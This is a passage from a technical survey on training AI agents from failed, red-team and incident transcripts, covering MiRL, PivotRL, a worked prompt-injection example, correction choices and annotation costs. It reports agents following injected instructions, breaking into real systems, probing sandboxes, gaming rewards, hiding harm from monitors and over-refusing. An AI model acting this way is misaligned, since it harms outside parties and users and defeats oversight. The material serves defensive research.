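Choosing tasks where the model misbehaves made training worse by 6 points on the first benchmark. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of those tasks. All 16 attempts failed in 42.9% of the groups, compared with 27.3% on random tasks, and the model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. A developer who collects failed tasks from a log and simply has the agent retry them may run into the same problem.

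Starting just before the errors added 7.9 points, but most of that gain only made up for the loss from training on harder tasks. Compared with ordinary training on random tasks, the gain was 1.9 points on one benchmark and 0.4 on the other. Part of it may also come from a head start. The prefixes come from runs in which the larger model had already repaired earlier mistakes, so the agent begins with part of the task done correctly. Tian and colleagues don't report a test that starts from random steps of the same repaired runs, which would have separated the head start from the effect of practising at the error. The judge's verdict made the clearest difference on both benchmarks.

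MiRL also seems to widen the range of tasks the model can solve, beyond making its usual successes more reliable. With 16 attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, MiRL solved 39.3% of the tasks at least once, and it stayed well ahead of the original model from 1 attempt through 16. TMax-4B did better than the original on a single attempt but fell behind it by 16, so it had apparently become more consistent but less varied. In separate tests on new prefixes, MiRL also repeated the errors it had trained on roughly half as often.

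With a quarter of the 189 tasks, MiRL still scored 42.0% on Terminal-Bench Lite, nine points above the untrained model. It scored 51.8% with all 189 tasks and only 52.4% with 378. Both benchmarks consist of terminal tasks, however, so they don't measure whether training harmed other abilities.

MiRL would need some adaptation to work on a deployed agent's failures. A log contains no repaired continuation after the first error, few logged tasks come with tests, and developers may be unable to restore the machine. They could still use the agent's confirmed failures instead of the profile to find recurring errors. They could then build practice tasks that have tests and tend to produce the same errors, and train on those tasks.

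### PivotRL and the limits of learning from good samples

PivotRL also trains from the middle of a run, but its prefixes come from expert runs. It is separate from PivotOPD, the household-task study of pivotal mistakes. The model samples several actions at a recorded step, and a verifier checks which are acceptable. Depending on the task, the verifier is a format check, a rule for equivalent commands or a language model. PivotRL keeps only the steps where the results are mixed and the average is low, which it calls pivots. Training then samples new actions at the pivots, one turn at a time, and reinforces the acceptable ones.

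At the expert's step 3 in the photo-library task, the verifier would accept comparing files byte by byte even if the expert had used checksums. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, requiring an exact match with the expert's text gave a score of 57.3%, slightly below SFT. Accepting equivalent actions raised the score to 59.7%, and then keeping only the pivots raised it to 63.8%. When steps were chosen at random instead, 71% taught the model nothing because its sampled actions either all succeeded or all failed.

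*PivotRL* compares the method with SFT on the same expert runs.

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 19.1% | 37.4% | 32.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

SFT did better on software, so the model's own samples are not always the best training material. PivotRL had a larger advantage outside the training tasks. On the eight unrelated benchmarks, PivotRL gained 0.2 points on average while SFT lost 9.8, and none of PivotRL's individual scores fell by more than 3.2 points.

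The researchers offer a theoretical reason. Suppose the model gives a total probability of ρ to the acceptable actions after some prefix. Training maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. The best policy then gives the acceptable actions a total probability of

ρe^(1/β) / (1 − ρ + ρe^(1/β)).

With ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the total probability of acceptable actions rises from 0.1 to 0.45. Each acceptable action becomes about 4.5 times as likely, and every other action falls to about 0.6 of its previous probability. Proportions within each group stay the same, so the relative likelihood of different phrasings of a good action doesn't change. SFT instead trains the model to favour one particular text over equally good ones.

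This helps explain why training on a model's own samples changes its style so little. It explains the steady mathematics scores less well, because the theorem treats each prefix separately, while in a real network an update at one prefix can change the answers at others, including mathematics problems.

PivotRL's expert prefixes also leave out the situations that the agent's own mistakes create. MiRL takes its prefixes from the agent's runs, but with the earlier errors repaired. This difference may partly explain why MiRL scored 4.6 points higher in Tian and colleagues' comparison, but the two methods also use different rewards, and Tian and colleagues ran their own version of PivotRL.

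Both methods work only if the model sometimes finds a good action by itself. If an agent makes the same mistake 95% of the time, eight samples contain a correct action only 34% of the time, so PivotRL's filter would discard about two out of three such prefixes. Yet, as shown earlier, frequent errors are often the most valuable to correct. Developers can wait until the agent improves, or use a signal that doesn't require the agent to sample a correct action, such as a teacher that has read the repair. They can also train on a demonstration of the right action, provided that they mix in enough other data and check the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

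## Using red-team and incident transcripts

Every method described so far starts with a run that failed at its task, but some of the most serious failures happen in runs that complete the task. OpenAI gives an example in its August 2026 report on an intrusion by its own agents. During training, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a local social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gained administrator access to the machine, changed the time and earned a positive reward.

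A red-team transcript records a failure that someone provoked on purpose, for example by planting hostile instructions where the agent would read them. An incident transcript records harm or an unauthorised action that nobody planned. In both cases the agent may have completed its task. If it did, the tests pass, so there is no failing test to trace the error back from. The prefix value doesn't help either, because an unauthorised shortcut can raise it.

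Choosing training runs by their results can therefore teach the harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward. Anthropic later tested a model trained on such environments in a simplified simulation of the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

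### The first unsafe action

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the prices of 20 office chairs from three suppliers and email the result. The agent can use a browser and the user's email account. One supplier's page contains hostile instructions.

| Step | What the agent does | Observation | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the user's note with the three addresses | Suppliers A, B and C | Sound |
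| 2 | Opens A's page | €2,400 | Sound |
| 3 | Opens B's page | €2,200, and a line telling AI assistants to email the customer's latest invoice to a given address to unlock trade prices | Sound |
| 4 | Decides that it needs the invoice and searches the inbox | One match | Adopts the page's instruction |
| 5 | Opens the invoice | Home address and bank details | Reads private data for no good reason |
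| 6 | Emails the invoice to the given address | Sent | Discloses private data |
| 7 | Opens C's page | €2,500 | Sound |
| 8 | Emails the user a correct comparison | Sent | Completes the task without mentioning the invoice |

This kind of attack is called a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar attack on the company's browser agent. A user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

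The first unsafe action is the earliest action that breaks a written safety policy, given what the agent could see at the time. This is step 6 if the policy only forbids disclosing data or changing systems without the user's permission, and step 4 if the policy also forbids obeying instructions found in tool results. Developers need to settle the policy's wording before anyone labels transcripts, or two careful reviewers will mark different steps.

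Step 4 is usually the better one to correct. h_3 already shows that the request came from a web page, and stopping at step 4 also keeps the agent from reading the invoice. But an agent that sometimes makes the mistake at step 4 also needs an example at h_5, where it can still decide not to send the invoice. At h_6 the agent has sent the email, so it should tell the user.

In a real incident, the harmful decision and the harm can be much further apart. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during "capture the flag" security exercises, where the model tries to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude was told in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 committed to publishing a malicious software package at around action 67 and did so at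 around action 1,400. A correction at publication would leave more than 1,300 earlier actions uncorrected, including attempts to find money for a phone number.

The model's own earlier actions also made it less likely to stop. Anthropic restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of samples when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. These are prompting results, so they don't show how training would work. But they suggest that training should include prefixes from well after the first bad decision, because an agent that stops correctly at action 67 may still continue from action 300.

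Sometimes no single action looks unsafe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was working on a public benchmark and had instructions to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, and made a public submission. The step to correct is probably the one where it put the benchmark's instructions above the user's, which looked harmless because the model had only decided where to post a result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

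### Finding the step when the agent's reasoning is misleading

An agent's reasoning often shows where it went wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent in the Hugging Face intrusion noted that its attack used a leaked credential and was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on because it wanted the solution. Since the agent already had the relevant facts, a correction for that step can keep its observation and change the decision that follows.

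The reasoning can also mislead a judge. Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation, and a monitor that read this reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. In another incident the reasoning helped, because the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not described the harm. It therefore makes sense to judge each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and to have a person examine the steps where the verdicts differ.

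Resampling gives a more direct measurement. Developers can estimate the agent's chance of taking an unsafe action from a given prefix, rather than its chance of completing the task. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The researchers restarted the model partway through the attack, sometimes after adding a piece of evidence.

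| Evidence added to the prefix | Samples in which the model acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference. Its reasoning did not cover whether anyone had given it permission. Training on a corrected action with the reasoning "this is a real company, so I should stop" would therefore teach the wrong lesson. The reasoning should be that nobody has authorised access to this company's systems.

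The prompts may also have contributed to these incidents, since none of them specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the scope and to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which can be false. Ordinarily, when a faulty prompt causes a failure, the prompt is fixed and the case is kept out of training. Here it is reasonable to fix the prompt and also train on the case, since an agent should not break into a company's systems just because its instructions were vague.

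### Four ways to correct the same step

To correct step 4 of the chair run, developers keep everything in h_3, including the hostile line on supplier B's page. Without that line, the example would only show an agent moving on to the next supplier. The line must also stay in the tool result, because moving it into the user's message would train the agent to disobey its user. The SFT mask then excludes the line from the loss, as it does any tool result.

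The red team's label, the attacker's notes and what later happened to the invoice are all hindsight. A reviewer may know that the address belongs to the red team, but the agent at h_3 doesn't. The corrected reasoning can include the facts that the request comes from a web page and that the user asked only for a price comparison, but it must not include a claim that the address belongs to a criminal.

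| Correction | Next action | Main drawback here |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the instruction and continue | Opens C's page | The user doesn't hear about the attack unless the final email mentions it |
| Ask the user | Asks whether to send the invoice to unlock trade prices | Interrupts the user, who may approve the attacker's request |
| Stop and report | Ends the run and describes the hostile line | The user gets no price from C |
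| Refuse the whole task | Declines to compare prices | The user's request was harmless |

The first is best in this example, with a sentence about the suspicious line in the final email. It also matches OpenAI's stated goal in training Atlas, which is to teach agents to ignore hostile instructions and keep to what the user wants.

Asking the user is better when they might want the action, for instance when a supplier shows prices only to account holders. The agent has to tell the user where the request came from. If it only asks "Shall I send your invoice to get trade prices?", it presents the attacker's idea as its own, and a busy user may simply agree.

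The agent should stop and report when it can't finish without doing something unauthorised. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. An agent also needs a working way to stop. In one of the Anthropic incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into someone else's system. Training that model to stop would have achieved little without repairing the harness.

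An agent should refuse the whole task when the user's own request is harmful. In the chair run, however, refusing would let anyone who can write on a web page stop the agent from doing its job.

Messages from other agents raise the same problem as web pages. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised that it shouldn't harm outside infrastructure and paused, but another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. A correction at that point should keep the go-ahead and the deadline in the prefix and have the agent decline.

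### How training on refusals harms ordinary work

Suppose developers collect several hundred prefixes like h_3 and train the agent to refuse at every one. The agent could learn to recognise attacks, but refusing more often in every context would lower the loss just as well. The data doesn't penalise unnecessary refusals, because every prefix in it calls for a refusal.

Attacks are rare in most deployments, so even a small increase in refusals can cause many failed tasks for each leak prevented. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tasks contain an attack. Training reduces the number of attacks the agent obeys from 6 to 1, but it also makes the agent abandon 3% of the harmless tasks. This prevents 5 leaks and causes about 300 failed tasks, which the attack success rate alone would not show. That might be acceptable for an agent that can make bank transfers, but probably not for one that compares chair prices.

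The remedy is to pair each attack with a harmless case that looks almost the same. For the chair run, the web page could stay the same while the user's own message asks the agent to send the latest invoice to that address, which makes sending it correct.

A short calculation shows why this works. Let p be the probability that the agent declines to send the invoice, and suppose it can't tell the two cases apart, so p is the same in both. Declining is right in the first case and wrong in the second. With a weight of λ on the harmless case, the loss is

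L = −log p − λ log(1 − p).

If λ = 0, meaning there are no harmless cases, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so the agent learns to always decline. If λ = 1 and p is the same for both cases, the lowest possible loss is 1.39, at p = 0.5. The agent can get below that only by telling the cases apart, and the only difference in this pair is whether the user asked for the invoice to be sent.

Ignoring the instruction and continuing does less harm than refusing, but an agent trained only on hostile pages may learn to ignore every instruction on a page, including "select 'business customer' to see prices without tax". The training set therefore also needs pages with useful instructions, where the correct action is to follow them.

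Preference pairs can discourage over-refusal directly. At h_3, developers can mark "ignore and continue" as better than obeying the page in one pair and better than refusing the whole task in another. With only the first pair, DPO could shift probability from obeying to refusing.

Concern about these side effects influenced which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. During training, Anthropic had early versions of environments in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these environments made the model lazy. Anthropic trained one version of the model with them and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary questions. Employees found the second model much more usable, its alignment scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it.

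Anthropic now calls removing the environments a mistake and no longer believes they were a major cause of laziness. Because the second version also had the new penalty, the original comparison could not separate the two effects. In a follow-up, researchers started from a checkpoint midway through training and added a broader set of alignment environments. They scored how far the model twisted evidence to justify its actions, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 with the extra environments. This is encouraging, but the scale measures the quality of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show how many harmful actions the training prevents or how much it hurts performance on harmless work.

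### What developers have reported doing

OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they respond to such transcripts. Their accounts differ on whether the transcripts lead to new training, new safeguards around the model, or both.

| Failures | Training reported | Other uses reported |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks on the Atlas browser agent (OpenAI) | Training against the attacks, with priority for those that still work | Improving monitoring, safety instructions and other safeguards |
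| Unwanted actions by a long-running internal model (OpenAI) | Training to remember instructions on long runs; no retraining on the failed runs reported | New evaluations, monitoring of whole runs, replay with new safeguards |
| The Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | Wider alignment training planned; no retraining on the incident runs reported | A new evaluation, stricter isolation, more monitoring |
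| Four break-ins during security exercises (Anthropic) | More alignment environments; no retraining on the transcripts reported | Resampling, new evaluations, tests of monitors |

Atlas is the clearest case of retraining. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can try it in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise it several times. Some of the attacks it found led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained the agent against the attacker and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI does not say whether the training corrected single steps or scored whole runs. It also gives no figures for attack success or performance on harmless tasks before and after the training, so the public evidence does not show how well the method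 works.

Atlas may be different because of the number of transcripts available. An automated attacker can produce failures for as long as developers run it, while real incidents are much rarer. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further case of similar severity. The four incidents comprised seven runs in all, far too few for a training set, though developers can learn from them what kinds of environment to build.

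While working on its long-running model, OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and that training for this skill kept the model aligned for longer. This training targets the weakness behind a failure instead of reproducing the transcript, so it may carry over better to new situations. OpenAI also says that better results on the evaluations it built from incidents led to safer behaviour in deployment, but it gives no numbers.

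Safety training does not always need transcripts. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best solution used just over 2,000 examples, built from simple templates or public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the alignment benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic warns that safety training might make models refuse more often. It excluded methods that reduced a limited set of other abilities, but abilities outside that set could still have suffered. The result suggests that a small dataset can change behaviour considerably, but the study worked from benchmark failures and didn't test correcting individual steps in logged runs.

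Monitoring and containment can reduce harm without changing the model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt cut the model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. So if incidents become rarer after a company retrains its agent and adds new safeguards, the safeguards may account for most of the drop. To find out how much the retraining helped, developers have to test the old and new models with the same harness, prompt and monitors.

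Sometimes it is simpler to discard the training that caused the problem. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, for example by adding notes addressed to a nonexistent "reviewer". The company rolled back three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from the earlier checkpoint. A rollback removes an unwanted habit only if the developers can tell when the model learned it, and it also discards everything useful the model learned afterwards.

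### Redaction and safe replay

Incident transcripts can contain passwords, private messages and working attack methods. Developers should replace each credential with a fake one in the same format, but they must preserve whatever should have made the agent suspicious. For example, if the address on supplier B's page belonged to a different company, the redacted transcript must still show two different companies.

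Cutting the run at the decision removes much of the sensitive material. The prefix h_3 in the chair run doesn't contain the invoice, because the agent opened the invoice only at step 5. An example that ends when an agent decides to attack leaves out the attack. Later prefixes, which teach the agent to stop once it has begun, need more redaction. Even if the mask keeps the method of attack out of the loss, anyone who can open the dataset can read the method, so developers have to limit access.

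Replaying a harmful run requires stricter isolation than the ordinary replay described earlier. The incidents at Anthropic began because an environment that should have been sealed was connected to the internet. Before replaying the chair run, developers should replace the mailbox and websites with local copies and confirm that no message can leave the test environment. When Anthropic's researchers let a run continue for several turns, they had a Claude model invent the tool results instead of using live systems.

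An agent may notice that it is in a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the exercises, its newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. During the training of Mythos 5, about 0.025% of episodes contained reckless or dishonest actions that the model excused by saying the environment was simulated. Since an agent can't reliably tell a simulation from real deployment, the reward should penalise unauthorised actions whatever the agent believes about its surroundings. More realistic environments would help too. Anthropic has studied the realism win rate, which measures how easily its audit transcripts can be told apart from real deployment.

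### When a transcript stops being a clean test

An incident prefix is a useful test as long as no model has trained on it. Anthropic sampled the next turn from several models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 declined to go ahead in about 23% of samples, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. But on the transcript of an internal research model, Opus 5 almost never declined. If Anthropic had trained these models on the first transcript, a high score there could mean only that they had memorised the right answer.

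Even when the prefix is unedited, the newer model has to continue another model's actions, and one turn says little about how it would behave over a run of a thousand turns. Replays also vary by chance, so a replay with no harmful action may mean only that the agent didn't attempt one that time. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It cautions that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

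Developers with many red-team transcripts can hold some back for testing, but they should divide them by type of attack. If 50 pages all promise trade prices in return for an invoice, training on 40 and testing on 10 would reveal little about how the agent handles a hostile calendar invitation. Developers with only a few incidents can write new scenarios that require the same decision in different circumstances. Anthropic built 12 scenarios to measure biased reasoning and ran each one five times. Such scenarios also stop being a clean test once developers train on them.

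Publishing a transcript can also invalidate tests built from it. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript for other researchers to study, so it may be in the training data of any later model trained on public text.

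## Annotation effort and computing cost

Jiang and colleagues trained their final customer-service agent on only 280 repairs, but each repair first required inspection, attribution, rewriting and verification. They gave most of that work to language models. When people do it, their time can easily cost more than the training.

| Part of the work | Main expense | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening logs | Computing | A model, with someone who knows the business rules for disputed cases |
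| Reading a run and marking the failed step | Staff time | Someone who understands the agent's tools and the task |
| Writing the correction | Staff time | A domain expert, unless the right action is obvious |
| Checking the correction | Staff time or computing | A second expert, or a program if developers know the right answer |
| Re-running branches | Computing | An engineer sets it up |
| Training | Computing | An engineer sets it up |

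Writing and checking corrections require the most domain knowledge. An engineer can see from a log that an agent gave a refund without asking for a photograph, but may not know whether the rules required one. In the photo-library task, by contrast, almost anyone who reads the instruction can see that the pictures' contents matter.

### How long people take to find the failed step

Zhang and colleagues report that three experts in AI agents spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours annotating Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs. For each run, the experts identified the agent and step at fault and gave the reason. This took an average of 27.5 minutes of staff time per run, although about two-thirds of the runs had at most 10 steps.

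One expert first read each run, then the experts discussed the uncertain labels and checked one another's labels for inconsistencies. Reading the log was often not enough. If an agent had searched the web, the annotator had to visit the same pages to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. For Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, Zhang and colleagues used only 30 randomly chosen questions from one of their two benchmarks, because long runs were so complex to annotate.

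In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with expertise in software engineering and log debugging labeled 148 runs. The first reading took about 30 minutes for a research task and 40 minutes for a software task. Four rounds of verification, at about 20 minutes each, brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes, so verification took at least two-thirds of the time.

The annotators marked all 841 errors they found, which took roughly 20 minutes per error. A developer who needs only one step from each run would need more annotation time per step, because someone still has to read the whole run.

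*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) converts these times into money at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. A run costs about $9.20 to label in Who&When and about $38 in TRAIL. That wage seems low for people with this expertise. At $80 an hour, the costs would be about $37 and $152. None of these costs includes writing a corrected action, since the annotators only had to find and describe the errors.

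Incident transcripts can take much longer to read. In the security exercise described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package at around action 1,400. Assuming 20 seconds per action, reading that far would take nearly eight hours.

Assigning related runs to the same annotator can save some of this time. In *CodeTracer*, each annotator took all the runs of a given task, from 15 combinations of model and agent software, so they had to learn the task only once and could quickly recognise repeated errors. For a deployed agent, the equivalent is to give one person all the failures that involve the same business procedure.

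Software can also do some of the routine work. *Annotrace* (2026) presents a tool that converts logs from six formats into a common list of steps, then has a model answer the annotation questions before a person does. Seeing the model's answers can bias the person's.

### Why developers have to keep paying for labels

Labels from an old version of an agent gradually stop describing the errors of newer versions. Ma and colleagues ran five models on the same escape-room puzzles, which combine planning, mathematics, code and tool use, and found that models can fail at different kinds of action. DeepSeek-R1 failed 54% of the actions that required picking out a clue among distractions, while no other model failed more than 3% of them. GPT-5.4 failed 34% of the planning actions, and DeepSeek-R1 failed none.

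Developers should budget for new labels in every round, even though a retrained agent will resemble its predecessor much more closely than these models resemble each other.

Ma and colleagues avoid manual annotation by building each puzzle from small tasks with known answers, so a program can label every action. They produced 5,200 labelled runs this way. The method can't label customer conversations, where nobody knows the right answers in advance, but developers could use it to build practice tasks around errors they have already found.

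### What it costs to have a model read the log

Shen and colleagues spent $53 running five judge models. Each judge read 57 runs once and 20 of them several times, so one reading cost about ten cents on average. The smallest model cost $0.30 in total and the most expensive $21.50.

The price depends heavily on how the judge reads. Suppose a run has 60 steps of 1,000 tokens each. A judge that reads the whole log once takes in 60,000 tokens. A judge that assesses each step from its prefix rereads everything before that step, so it takes in

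1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) = 1,830,000 tokens,

about 30 times as many. Tian and colleagues list a price of $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5. At that price, the single reading costs $0.30 and the step-by-step reading $9.15, about as much as a Who&When label from a person at $20 an hour. The provider charges a tenth of the usual price for text it has stored from an earlier request, which would cut the $9.15 to about $1.20. The judge's own output would add a little to each figure.

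### What it costs to re-run the agent

Measuring how the agent's chance of success changes through a run takes far more computation. The study by Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations per failed run, broken down as follows.

| Purpose | Continuations per run |
|---|---|
| Screening the saved points | 111 |
| Confirming the largest fall | 72 |
| Certifying the point of no return | 58 |
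| Testing the steps that judges had marked | 55 |
| Narrowing a fall down to one step | 35 |

Developers who don't want to evaluate judges can leave out the 55 continuations that test the judges' labels. Shen and colleagues simulated this version and several that need fewer resources, using the curves they had already measured.

| Version | Continuations per run | Finds the decisive step | Comes within three steps |
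|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, without testing judges | 276 | 28% | 47% |
| Testing a judge's label first | 255 to 267 | 26 to 27% | 45 to 48% |
| Fewer saved points | 230 | 28% | 50% |
| Four continuations per point in screening, not eight | 203 | 16% | 34% |
| Screening and narrowing only | 147 | 16% | 34% |

Using fewer saved points is the best trade-off, since it saves 46 continuations and loses no accuracy. Starting from a judge's label saves little because the label rarely marks the right place. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, the procedure confirmed the label in only 40 of 940 simulations.

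Shen and colleagues ran 15,576 continuations to study 47 failed runs. For comparison, MiRL used about 26,200 attempts to train its agent to its best saved version, though the models and tasks differ. Few developers could run enough continuations to measure hundreds of failures this way.

Directly testing a correction with 16 continuations after the corrected action and 16 after the original takes 32 in total, about a tenth as many as measuring a full curve. Critical Step Optimization ran one continuation per approved alternative and probably used about six for every preference pair it kept. It makes sense for most developers to test corrections and measure full curves only for a small sample.

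### What the training bill includes

Tian and colleagues compare the cost of MiRL with two other methods that trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same number of tasks.

| Method | Total cost | Preparation included | Best saved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiRL | $1,960 | Finding, repairing and classifying the agent's errors | Step 100 of 160 |
| PivotRL | $999 | Sampling actions at recorded steps to choose the useful ones | Step 595 of 1,168 |
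| RaR+ | $770 | Writing a scoring guide for each task | Step 80 of 160 |

Each total combines the price of the tokens that the trained model read and wrote, at the rates of a commercial training service, with the fees for every other model involved, such as the judge. The totals exclude rented graphics processors because Tian and colleagues price the training as a service. They report MiRL's processor time separately, as 202.8 hours on A100 chips.

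The totals also count training only up to the best saved version, but developers have to train past that point and test several saved versions to identify it. If each training step costs the same, running MiRL to step 160 would raise its training cost by 60%.

MiRL costs more partly because its reward is harder to earn. In 42.2% of its groups, no attempt earned a reward, compared with 25.3% for PivotRL and 0.13% for RaR+, which gives partial credit. MiRL scored 4.2 points higher than RaR+ on Terminal-Bench Lite but cost $1,190 more, or about $280 per extra point. RaR+ scored 14.8 points higher than the untrained model, at about $52 per point. A developer with a small budget could therefore reasonably start with RaR+.

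All three were cheap compared with training on a large pool of tasks. MiRL cost 56% as much as TMax-4B, which implies that TMax-4B cost about $3,500. That figure is less certain because Tian and colleagues had to estimate TMax-4B's compute use from its published settings.

### From 12,746 errors to 219 usable prefixes

MiRL found 12,746 wrong steps but trained on only 219 prefixes, or 1.7% of them. Most of the reduction was deliberate, so the process was less wasteful than that percentage suggests.

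| Stage | Number | Reason for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps found in two attempts at each of 2,017 tasks | 12,746 | |
| Wrong steps of the eight common types | About 6,640 | The rest were rare or specific to one task |
| Prefixes sampled | 640 | Tian and colleagues chose 80 of each type |
| Prefixes that replayed exactly | 219 | The other 421 gave different output |

Only the last row measures a loss that the developers could not avoid under their matching rule. If all 6,640 steps had replayed at the same 34% rate, they would have had about 2,270 usable prefixes. The true number could be quite different, since the sample contained equal numbers of each type and some types may replay more easily than others. More usable prefixes were clearly available, because Tian and colleagues sampled again from the same errors for a larger experiment and doubled the number of training tasks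 to 378.

The rate at each stage is therefore the useful figure for other developers. A developer with 200 logged failures has no surplus to sample from, so every prefix that fails to replay is lost unless they train on it as text.

### Collecting corrections during ordinary work

A company can save much of the reading time if its staff already read the agent's output. Suppose customer-service staff read each conversation and approve the agent's reply before the agent sends it. Each reply they edit becomes a corrected action for an exact prefix. If they edit 100 replies and spend 15 extra seconds on each to choose a reason from a list, the company pays for 25 minutes of annotation a day.

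These edits still need checking, because some will only change the tone and others will use information the agent didn't have, such as what a customer said on the phone. Training on the second kind would cause the same problem as hindsight. An unedited reply is weak evidence that the agent was right, because a busy person may approve it without reading closely. Staff also see only the agent's next message, so they may correct a bad reply when the real mistake was an earlier tool call.

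A low customer rating saves less annotation effort because it can flag a conversation for review, but someone else still has to find the error and write the correction.

### A hypothetical budget

The following budget covers 1,000 runs that a screening model flagged. All its figures are invented, though the 30 minutes allowed for marking a step is close to the time it took for Who&When. The developers train on the text of each correction, so they don't restore the machine.

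| Stage | Runs | Minutes each | Total hours | Pass rate | Runs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the failure and its cause | 1,000 | 6 | 100 | 40% | 400 |
| Mark the failed step | 400 | 30 | 200 | 75% | 300 |
| Write a correction | 300 | 15 | 75 | 100% | 300 |
| Have a second person check it | 300 | 10 | 50 | 70% | 210 |

The work takes 425 hours and yields 210 accepted corrections, or about 2 hours each. At $20 an hour, it costs $8,500, more than four times MiRL's computing bill. One person working full-time would need about 14 weeks to produce 280 corrections, the size of the dataset that Jiang and colleagues used.

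The time per accepted correction, in minutes, is

[6 / (0.40 × 0.75) + 30 / 0.75 + 15 + 10] / 0.70 = (20 + 40 + 25) / 0.70 = 121.

Each stage's pass rate divides the cost of that stage and all earlier ones, so the last pass rate divides the entire cost. The next table changes one assumption at a time, either doubling a stage's minutes or halving its pass rate.

| Changed assumption | Hours per accepted correction |
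|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Checking takes 20 minutes | 2.3 |
| Writing takes 30 minutes | 2.4 |
| Confirming a failure takes 12 minutes | 2.5 |
| Only 20% of flagged runs are suitable failures | 2.5 |
| Marking the step takes 60 minutes | 3.0 |
| Only 37.5% of failures yield an agreed step | 3.5 |
| Only 35% of corrections pass the check | 4.0 |

The acceptance rate at the final check has the largest effect on annotation effort, so developers should run a small batch through the whole process before they annotate hundreds of runs. If reviewers reject most corrections because they target the wrong step or use hindsight, better annotator instructions will save more effort than faster reading.

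Some assumptions are more uncertain than others, which doubling every figure ignores. The share of flagged runs that are suitable failures could easily be far below 40%, for example if the screening model relies on customer ratings. At 5%, each accepted correction takes 5.4 hours, and the 1,000 runs yield only about 26. Developers with such weak flags should improve the screening first.

A model's suggestions could halve the time for marking a step to 15 minutes, which would reduce the total to about 1.5 hours per correction. But the saving disappears if misleading suggestions lower the final acceptance rate from 70% to about 54%. It would be worse if the second reviewer saw the same misleading suggestion and also accepted it, because the wrong step would go into the training data while the time per correction still looked low.

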